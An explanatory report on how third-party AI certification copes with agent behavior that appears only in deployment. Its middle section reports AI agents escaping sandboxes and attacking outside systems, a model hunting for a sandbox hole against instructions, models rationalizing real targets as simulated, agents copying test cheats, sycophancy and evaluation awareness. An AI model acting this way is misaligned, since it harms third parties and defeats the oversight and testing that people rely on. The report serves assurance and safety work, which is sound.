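# How third-party AI certification handles behavior that appears only in deployment

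## What an AI certificate says, and what testing before release can miss

In AI certification, an outside body examines an AI system, or the company that makes or runs it, and states that it meets published criteria. Companies show the certificates to customers and insurers, and some laws require a similar outside check before a product goes on sale. Certification developed for manufactured goods such as kettles, where the product sold is nearly identical to the one tested. It is less suited to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, usually through software tools. An agent's owner can change those tools, and so change what the agent does, the day after the examination.

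In a hypothetical case, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that can look up orders, read the returns policy and pass refund requests to a human clerk. Testers run several hundred conversations with it, some of them hostile, and the agent applies the policy correctly. An auditor reviews the records, and the retailer gets its certificate. Two months later the retailer, short of clerks, connects a tool that lets the agent pay refunds directly. The agent's standing instruction is still to settle complaints quickly. When a customer complains about shoes he bought five months ago, well outside the returns window, the agent uses the new tool to refund him. The model has not changed and the test results in the auditor's file are still accurate, but they come from tests in which the agent could only pass refund requests to a clerk.

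The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) records a certificate under AIUC-1, a scheme for AI agents, for a company that sells customer-service agents like the one in the refund story. That story is fictional and has nothing to do with Ada, but its mechanics are realistic. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk whose refund tool pays out on an order even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real payments interface would. He planted faults in correct runs and had a language model grade them. Where a fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, a grader that saw only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs no more often than the clean runs they came from. The same model, told to check each step, flagged all of those faults and none of 100 clean runs. Because these were planted faults in a toy environment, the rates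 are weak evidence about real agents. But the same limit applies to real agents, because nobody can find a skipped check by reading replies that show no sign of it.

### From criteria to certificate

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), defines most of the terms used here. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, process, company or person meets legal or technical requirements. A scheme owner first publishes the criteria and the method. An assessor then gathers evidence, such as test results, logs and written policies, and examines it against the criteria in an audit. Someone reviews this work and decides whether it demonstrates conformity. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate with a scope that defines what it applies to.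 Afterwards the certifier can repeat some of the checks, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

Accreditation is recognition by a higher body that an auditor, certifier or tester is competent and impartial. BSI, the British standards and certification company, advertises accreditation from three national bodies (ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in Britain) to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. By accrediting BSI, these bodies vouch for BSI as a certifier, not for any company's AI.

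ISO/IEC leave it fairly open where the accreditation body at the top of the chain gets its authority, which can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the scheme owner. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the startup behind AIUC-1 accredits the scheme's auditors itself. "Accredited" on a certificate can therefore mean rather different things, and a buyer needs to ask who granted the accreditation. ISO/IEC also note in their definition that a certificate does not by itself give the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

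An evaluation is narrower than a certification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or analyzes properties of AI systems or of the organizations that operate them. An evaluation can produce a number with no pass mark, while certification needs criteria set beforehand and a decision about whether the evidence meets them. Evaluations often supply part of that evidence, but not always. If a scheme's criteria concern only policies and records, a certifier can make the decision without running the AI system.

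In a self-assessment the provider does the checking, and ISO/IEC call the resulting statement a declaration. An outside firm that works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as the first party. A third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the object as a user. The argument for requiring one is familiar from accounting. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer that wants to ship has reasons to narrow the scope of its safety team's work or to press for an early sign-off. But independent assessors have poorer access to the system, and independence corrects only for bias. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remain notoriously hard to build, whoever runs them. In the refund case, the retailer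 and the auditor can both be honest and the auditor can still certify an agent that will misbehave in March.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines verification as confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and validation as confirming that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. A buyer who looks at an agent's certificate cares almost entirely about the future, but most of the evidence behind the certificate is about the past. Under these definitions, using that evidence to support a claim about future use can show only that the claim is plausible.

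### Four things an outside body can examine

The term "certified AI" can mean four main things, depending on what the certifier examined. The retailer's new refund tool affects each one differently.

| Object | What the assessor examines | After the retailer adds the refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| An organization's management system: the policies, roles, procedures and records by which it runs an activity | Whether the retailer has a working procedure for approving changes to its AI | The certificate can stand, if the procedure exists and staff generally follow it |
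| One application | The customer-service system in its setting, often with an assessment catalog: a structured set of questions, criteria and measures | The answers about money and human control are out of date |
| A configured agent | One model with its prompts, tools and permissions | The agent in the file and the agent in use are different |
| A product under law | The product as its provider puts it on the market, against legal requirements | The outcome turns on whether the law treats the tool as a large enough change |

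The EU's AI Act is the main example of the legal route. Depending on the product, the provider either carries out the conformity assessment itself or has to bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that an EU member state has designated.

People who write about AI assurance disagree about what to assess. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, want evidence tied to a single deployment, because that is where the risk arises. They identify a deployment by its model version, the software around the model, its tools, its credentials, its operating environment, an accountable owner and the time when all this was in force. Brundage and colleagues, who write about the companies that build the most capable models, want auditors to assess the whole organization, since a sound test of an isolated component can still lead to a wrong conclusion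 about the company's overall risk. Hsu and colleagues' approach suits the refund case better, because only a record of the exact configuration would show that the running agent no longer matched the certified one. But auditors assessing the organization could have asked another important question, which is why nobody had to approve the tool before it went live.

A certificate's scope is often vaguer than any row of the table. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an audit covered, and warns that a scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate does not cover what the buyer will use.

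### Where deployment-only behavior comes from

Most AI testing has been static evaluation, which scores a fixed system on fixed inputs outside its place of use. The standard example is an exam of several thousand multiple-choice questions. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they do measure something, but they leave out most of an agent's job. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) notes that a model can score well on them and then fail as an agent because it omits a tool call or drifts from policy. Tests that let the agent act can also mislead. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), deployers tend to take a high score as a sign that an agent is ready for use, although the agent may have bypassed a security policy or skipped a required confirmation to get it.

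Deployment-only behavior is behavior that appears in real use but not in testing before release. Whether a behavior qualifies therefore depends on the testing. If the retailer's testers had connected the refund tool and tried it on old orders, they would have seen the wrongful refund before release, and it would not have counted as deployment-only. Most such behavior comes from four sources, against which any certification scheme can be judged: configuration, interaction, change over time, and the system's recognition that it is being tested.

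*Configuration* means the tools, permissions and prompts around the model. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) with read-only credentials, which poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for the live systems. The refund tool falls under configuration, and so does a reworded prompt, since language models can respond quite differently to small changes of wording. Some agents hardly have a fixed configuration to test. Hsu and colleagues describe a platform at the payments company Stripe where one agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams continuously create and modify their own agents. On platforms of this type, the software selects an agent's tools for each session.

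*Interaction* covers long tasks, users and other agents. Long tasks give errors more chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100 and its errors are independent, it will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60 times in 100, and a test of five-step tasks would give little hint of that. Interaction between agents can also cause failures even when each agent acts defensibly. Suppose the retailer's agent tells a carrier's agent that a parcel may be lost, the carrier's agent records it as lost, and the retailer's agent reads that record as proof and pays. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that failures between organizations' agents can lie beyond the reach of any single organization's controls. A certifier who examines only one company's agent can miss these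 failures too.

*Change over time* includes model updates, shifting data and the agent's own memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that store their experience, includes a hypothetical scenario in which an agent remembers giving full refunds for lost packages, then also gives them to customers who had signed for their goods. This shows how an agent could go wrong with its model, prompt and tools unchanged since the audit. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

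The remaining source is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it acts. Test orders tend to look odd, with round prices and a customer called Test Customer. An agent might check eligibility carefully on these orders but skip the check on real ones, and researchers have measured behavior of this general type in current models. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically. Testers can address configuration differences by copying the live configuration, and the effects of memory by testing again next month. But if the agent can spot the test, more testing of the same sort produces more clean results that are no more reliable than the earlier ones.

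An operating envelope is the set of goals, tools, data, permissions and limits within which an organization has approved a system to run. A material change is a change large enough to put an earlier assessment in doubt. The refund tool clearly takes the agent outside its envelope and is a material change, so it ought to reopen the assessment. It is harder to tell whether a hundred new entries in the agent's memory do the same. Hsu and colleagues observe that a deployment can go out of bounds without anyone at the institution deciding that it should.

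### Why a spam filter is easier

Earlier AI systems were easier to certify. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, call image classifiers, spam filters and credit-risk models static. Each maps an input to an output in a single step, usually without memory, and a person decides what to do with the result. A spam filter, for example, has few settings and handles each message separately. Its accuracy declines as spammers change their wording, but its owner can measure the decline by testing it on recent mail. Nothing rewards the filter for distinguishing test mail from real mail, either.

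An agent repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes what happened, so each action depends on the results of earlier ones. Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for computer security, says that context, the available tools and the responses of other systems can change an agent's behavior, and concludes that a static risk assessment is not enough.

The goal makes this worse, because the agent may use anything within reach to pursue it. A spam filter can't use a new output category until someone retrains it, but an agent can pick up a new tool from a written description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside software. The retailer's engineers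 never taught their agent to refund old shoes, but they gave it complaints to close and later added a quick way to close them.

Mohammadi's toy support desk has seven tools, and a correct run takes six steps. That allows 7^6, or 117,649, different sequences of six tool calls, not counting differences in what the agent types into each tool. Adding an eighth tool more than doubles the count, to 262,144. A tester doesn't need to try them all, because most are senseless and no competent agent would produce them, but the tester still has to guess which ones the agent will produce in use.

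A correct result is also weaker evidence for an agent than for a classifier, because the agent may have reached it through steps that would cause problems in other situations. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot controller could only use its extreme settings, full on or full off. It matched conventional controllers on the standard benchmarks, though driving real hardware that way can damage it. Similarly, if every customer in the test set is entitled to a refund, a refund agent that never checks eligibility will still pay the right people. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators often ask whether a model's output is correct, but for an agent they must ask whether the system behaved correctly over time, under uncertainty and within its constraints. A folder of labeled mail is enough to test a spam filter, but testing the refund agent requires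 a record of each step and test customers who are not entitled to refunds.

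## Evidence that AI systems behave differently in use

The most detailed public evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute reported themselves. The incident reports show that a behavior can happen in a working system, but seldom how often it does. The experiments give rates, but only for artificial tasks. Certifiers will mostly want to know whether a fuller test before release would have caught the problem, which is true in some cases.

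### An update that passed its checks

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see a problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

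OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Automated tests of skills and behavior generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and tracks their reactions, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against the good results from the automated and A/B tests and released the update.

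In its early assessment, the company attributes the flattery to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to training, and users sometimes reward agreement. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

A fuller test would very probably have caught this. Testers could have written a few hundred conversations in which the user is angry or plainly mistaken, and compared the old version's replies with the new one's. But realistic conditions don't help much if testers measure the wrong thing. The A/B test involved real users, and its results were misleading because it recorded whether they were pleased.

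The episode also shows how quickly a model can change after certification. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. If an auditor had approved a company's use of ChatGPT in March 2025, the company would have been using a different model under the same name by the end of April, with no obvious reason to request another audit.

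### What the setup changes

A model's behavior can depend heavily on the instructions and software it runs with. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they got online by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied their software packages. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to agents trying to cheat on their tasks. The company later built a test for the tendency to compromise infrastructure during this kind of exercise, and found that the tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual standing instructions and surrounding software.

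In the refund story, the test setup was safe and the live one was not. At OpenAI, the stripped-down test setup was the dangerous one. In both cases, the results from one setup were a poor guide to the other. If an auditor tests an agent with its standing instructions in place and the owner later rewrites them, the certificate may depend on a protection that no longer exists.

These agents were in a test, not in deployment, and count as evidence about real use only because they reached systems that nobody had meant to include. The same is true of the incidents Anthropic found when it searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no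 internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally took its target machine off the network, which made the exercise impossible to solve. The model tried to abort, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also found a machine belonging to an outside party and gained administrator access to it. If the abort command had worked, the same exercise would presumably have shown a model that stops when it gets stuck.

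The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behavior under settings it chose deliberately. It ran security exercises 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access open and switching off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions toward real people and organizations, spread over ten runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused.

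Some of AISI's runs used a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. The behavior seems to have depended a good deal on the model: Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs combined.

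Anthropic says it had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added one. Such a setup is fairly easy to test once someone has thought of it, but Anthropic had not, even though it runs these exercises routinely. A certifier working from a published list of criteria would probably not have caught the problem earlier either.

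### What long tasks and other agents change

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, then paused that access because of failures that its existing tests had not captured. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one and posted its results on GitHub, following the contest's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already copied the idea.

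Earlier models had given up on the posting step. A half-hour test would have found that this model stayed in its sandbox too. Catching the failure before release required a test about as long as the real work, and probably also two conflicting sets of instructions.

The effect of other agents is easier to measure, because an experimenter can hold the model fixed and change only what it sees. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. He fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Each agent got a programming problem and some visible tests. One test contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and allowed the agent to write "ABORT" and explain instead. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore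 almost always cheated.

These are results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem, plus a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests counts as accepted | 44% |
| A shared record with one teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater | 68% |
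| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. An auditor would have found a small problem when testing this agent alone, but a very serious one when testing it beside one successful cheat. The reviewer's row shows a problem for companies that rely on one agent to check another. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where the next agent could read it.

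Vaid thinks an "accepted" label works as permission to copy a cheat. The record also shows how to cheat, because it contains code that passes a test honest code cannot pass. Both probably contribute. Copying fell a lot but didn't stop when the same cheat was marked as rejected or left unmarked.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In a separate experiment, where the record had already accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

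The experiments were limited to programming problems that each had a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat himself. The effect of exposure also faded in some settings. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a fresh problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

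If the effect carries over to other work, the case log in the refund story is a risk to the retailer. One agent refunds a customer who isn't owed a refund, the case is logged as resolved, and the other agents read the log. Nobody has tested this. A tester could give an agent a log containing a bad refund, and Vaid recommends something similar for advanced models, but the tester would have to guess which bad example will later appear in the real log.

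Agents influenced each other on a much larger scale outside the laboratory, during the break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and says these tools are often unreliable, so the finer details may be wrong.

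Agents in the attack sometimes recognized that it went beyond their assigned task. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because it was about to act on a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorization. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. In Reid and colleagues' framework, this was the easiest setting to govern, because a single organization controlled every agent and could in principle have stopped them all.

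More testing might not have prevented the attack. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, six weeks earlier, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know what it meant. Some of GPT-4o's testers had also noticed something. Both cases support Brundage and colleagues' view that auditors should examine the whole organization, including how it handles warnings.

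### When a model decides that it is in a test

In two of Anthropic's incidents, models concluded that they were in a simulation and behaved worse. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the reverse, that a model will behave well only while it thinks it is being tested.

Anthropic first explained its incidents as a more or less reasonable mistake: the instructions had said there was no internet access, so the models took real systems for part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation because of a case involving Mythos 5. The model had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

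To check that claim, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to call the systems real. So the model could recognize the signs, but when it had a task to finish, it interpreted them in a way that let it continue. It was also more willing to admit harm after Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the reply, so auditors who interview a model may get less candid answers.

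Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. When Anthropic asked it at points during the attack whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said it had authorization. Anthropic then reran the scenario with different cues. The model probed or read from the company's site in about 69% of reruns with nothing changed, and in about 67% when a registration record showed that the business was years old. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to about 23%, nearly all of it reading only, and a note from the operator prohibiting access reduced it to zero.

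Knowing that the target was real made no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, but a plain prohibition did. An exercise that included the operator's note would have recorded perfect behavior, even though the model could have behaved quite differently in real use if the owner left the note out.

Anthropic has since built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. If the systems were real, they might stop, or they might convince themselves that the systems were simulated, as Mythos 5 did. More simulated runs would make the 30% estimate more precise, but wouldn't show how the models would act on real systems.

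Developers look for evaluation awareness before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, lists it among the subjects of the alignment assessment. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's case for the model included the claims that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from it. In the February version of its review, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, meaning how much it could miss.

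By then, the early version of Opus 4.6 with the broken abort command had entered an outside party's machine, and Anthropic did not notice until August. The incident does not refute the claim about goals, because the model was doing its assigned exercise and had repeatedly tried to quit. But a customer would have been wrong to take the claim as general reassurance about the model's conduct.

### Where tests did predict behavior

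Tests before release had given some warning of the 2026 incidents but had not shown how serious the misbehavior could become. Anthropic points out that earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same conduct. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials, and Claude Fable 5 had found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business after earlier calling the practice unethical.

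Laboratory results for Mythos 5 also match real events. It did worst in Anthropic's new simulations and was responsible for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions at AISI. However, Anthropic modeled the simulations partly on those events, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from OpenAI's long-running model. OpenAI turned the failures it had seen in internal use into new tests, and it reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behavior in production. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and because it added closer monitoring at the same time, the improvement can't be attributed to the tests alone. The tests also couldn't have prevented the original failures, because OpenAI wrote them in response to those failures.

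The incidents may be weak evidence about how ordinary products behave. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and a later search of some 481 million transcripts found no further case as serious as the four already known. The average doesn't measure the risk in a run where the agent is stuck and has a way out, but it suggests that such runs are rare. Anthropic also considers the behavior unlikely unless someone has ordered the model to attack something, and says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is outside testing.

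Laboratory rankings of models may not hold in other settings either. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most law-abiding model in Vaid's experiments, ahead of every OpenAI model he tried. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheating far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and setups. Still, they make it risky to assume that a model which doesn't copy other agents' misconduct in one test will behave the same way in a customer's system.

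## Certifying the organization: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and the AI Controls Matrix

Since results from one setup can be a poor guide to another, an outside body may learn more by examining the company that runs the agent, including whether staff would notice the agent going wrong and whether anyone would then fix it. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system and can be applied by organizations of any size that provide or use AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical edition. According to the standard's introduction, AI that keeps learning, and so changes its behavior during use, needs special consideration. The text dates from 2023, when few companies ran agents.

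### What the company decides before the audit

The company sets the scope of its management system and writes it down. The retailer in the refund story could include its customer-service agent and leave out the software that sets its prices. The company then assesses the risks of the AI within that scope, using its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and chooses controls for them. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a cap on refunds or a rule that two people must approve each new tool.

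The standard includes a reference list of controls. Sigman (2025) counts 38 of them in *ISO 42001*; he works for Schellman, which audits companies against the standard. A company compares the controls it has chosen with the list and may leave out a listed control if it gives a reason. It records its choices and reasons in a statement of applicability. Managers then approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.

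These decisions limit what an auditor can later object to. If the retailer's managers have accepted in writing that the agent will sometimes pay a wrongful refund of up to $100, one of $90 does not by itself put the retailer in breach of the standard. A buyer will therefore usually learn more from the statement of applicability than from the certificate.

### Two stages of audit

NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, first asks about the company's scope and counts the employees involved in the life cycle of its AI. It uses the headcount to set a base audit time, then adjusts that time by percentages for factors such as regulated business, complex systems, sensitive uses and outside suppliers. Headcount is an odd starting point for agents. If six people look after the retailer's AI, the base time is the same whether the agent handles a hundred complaints a week or a hundred thousand, although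 the adjustments may make up some of the difference.

Stage 1 is mostly a review of documents. NSAI's auditors look at the scope, management's commitment and the design of the controls, and discuss any gaps with the company. Sigman says this typically takes one or two days.

In stage 2, which he estimates takes one to three weeks, the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records. At the retailer, an auditor might pick twenty changes made to the agent in the past six months, ask to see the approval for each, and ask one of the engineers how she got her change approved.

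If the company has not met a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. The standard defines corrective action as removing the cause and preventing a recurrence, so approving a forgotten change after the fact is not enough. The retailer would have to find out why someone was able to skip the approval. Once the company has dealt with its nonconformities, the certifier decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the two years after the first.

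### The controls closest to behavior

Four parts of the reference list relate most directly to what an AI system does. The right-hand column gives examples of evidence the retailer might show for each.

| Control | What the company has to do | Evidence that would normally satisfy an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Define tests for the AI system and criteria for using them | A test plan with pass marks, results from several hundred conversations, a signed decision to release |
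| Operation and monitoring | Define how it will run, watch and maintain the system | Weekly reports, the name of the person who reads them, repair tickets |
| Event logs | Record what the system does in use | Dated entries for conversations and tool calls |
| Impact assessment | Assess what deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to people and society | A dated assessment, and signs that the company used it in its risk assessment |

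Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh quote the testing requirement, which says the organization must "define and document verification and validation measures for the AI system". The retailer chooses the tests and the pass marks. The auditor checks that the retailer chose some, ran them and acted on the results, and can do this without interacting with the agent. An auditor may ask for a demonstration, but certification does not require one.

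A separate series of standards, ISO/IEC 42119, covers methods for testing AI. According to the catalog entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, the series has a part on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require companies to use the series.

Test reports are often the least useful evidence about deployment-only behavior because they describe the system before release. Logs are more promising. Aviso Consultancy's *AI system recording of event logs* reproduces the standard's guidance, which suggests logging that can detect when a system is performing outside its intended operating conditions. This is close to checking that the system stays within those conditions, but the guidance lists it only as something logging "can include". A retailer that records every refund but never checks any against its returns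 policy would probably still have an acceptable log.

The impact assessment must account for the specific technical setting in which the company deploys the system. An agent that pays refunds operates in a different setting from one that passes requests to a clerk. If the retailer's assessment is dated March and the refund tool went live in May, an auditor can tell from the dates alone that the assessment does not cover the current agent.

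### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets the rules for certifiers. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of audit training and some prior auditing experience. Team leaders also need experience of 42001 audits, but information security audits can substitute during a transition period that can run through 2027. Some people now leading AI audits may therefore have gained their experience on audits unrelated to AI.

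The team as a whole must know every control on the reference list and be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system responsible. Tracing incidents is valuable for agents, whose failures may first be discovered in use. The listed skills also include knowledge of AI methods and tools, but not experience in attacking or testing an agent.

Certifiers may not advise their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits under any name or outsource the certification work. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit has to wait. Auditors can therefore insist on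 seeing records of an agent's conduct, but only if they judge the records necessary.

The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorize the company to label products, processes or services. The retailer can tell customers that it has a certified AI management system, but it can't put a 42001 badge on the agent's chat window. To label the agent, it would need certification under a product scheme, where ISO/IEC allow the management-system certificate to count as part of the evidence.

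### SOC 2: an accountant's report without AI criteria

In the United States, software and cloud companies more often show customers a SOC 2 report. An independent accountant examines a service company's controls and gives an opinion on them, so the result is an attestation, not a certificate. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) describes such reports as assurance to customers that the controls over their data are suitably designed and operating effectively. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months.

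The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, publishes the SOC 2 criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Sigman notes that they contain no specific requirements for governing AI, although a company can ask the accountant to include its own AI controls. This was still the case in August 2026.

The AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria in the autumn. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft has new "points of focus" on subjects including model monitoring, prompt manipulation and automated decision-making. Points of focus help a company and its accountant interpret a criterion, but the accountant need not find that the company has met each one. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will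 apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, so customers will not see them in reports before 2028 unless companies adopt them early. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA has separately proposed an update to the criteria for how companies describe their systems. The AICPA has also joined the company behind AIUC-1 in offering an AI certification, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

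Even the existing criteria can expose a problem with an agent, because they cover software changes and access. Suppose the retailer made 200 changes to its systems during the period, and one of them, the refund tool, was never approved. A competent accountant who samples 25 changes at random has a one in eight chance of drawing that one, and needs no knowledge of AI to notice the missing approval. The quality of SOC 2 audits varies, however. And if the agent starts to overpay because of something in its memory, or because it copied another agent's bad decision, there may be no change record to sample.

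### What an auditor does under the AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix is a list of controls written for AI, some of them specifically for agents. In June 2026 its publisher, the Cloud Security Alliance, issued instructions for auditors of companies that build applications on AI models, titled *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026). The instructions are more detailed than anything in SOC 2 about agents. Each step begins with a verb such as "verify", "review" or "inspect", and how directly the auditor must examine a running agent depends largely on how one reads those verbs.

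| Control | The auditor's step | Does the auditor have to run the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent boundaries | Verify that the company has defined and approved the agent's roles, permitted actions and interfaces | No. A list and an approval record will do |
| Agent boundaries | Verify that technical barriers enforce those limits | Unclear. The auditor could read the settings or have the agent try something forbidden |
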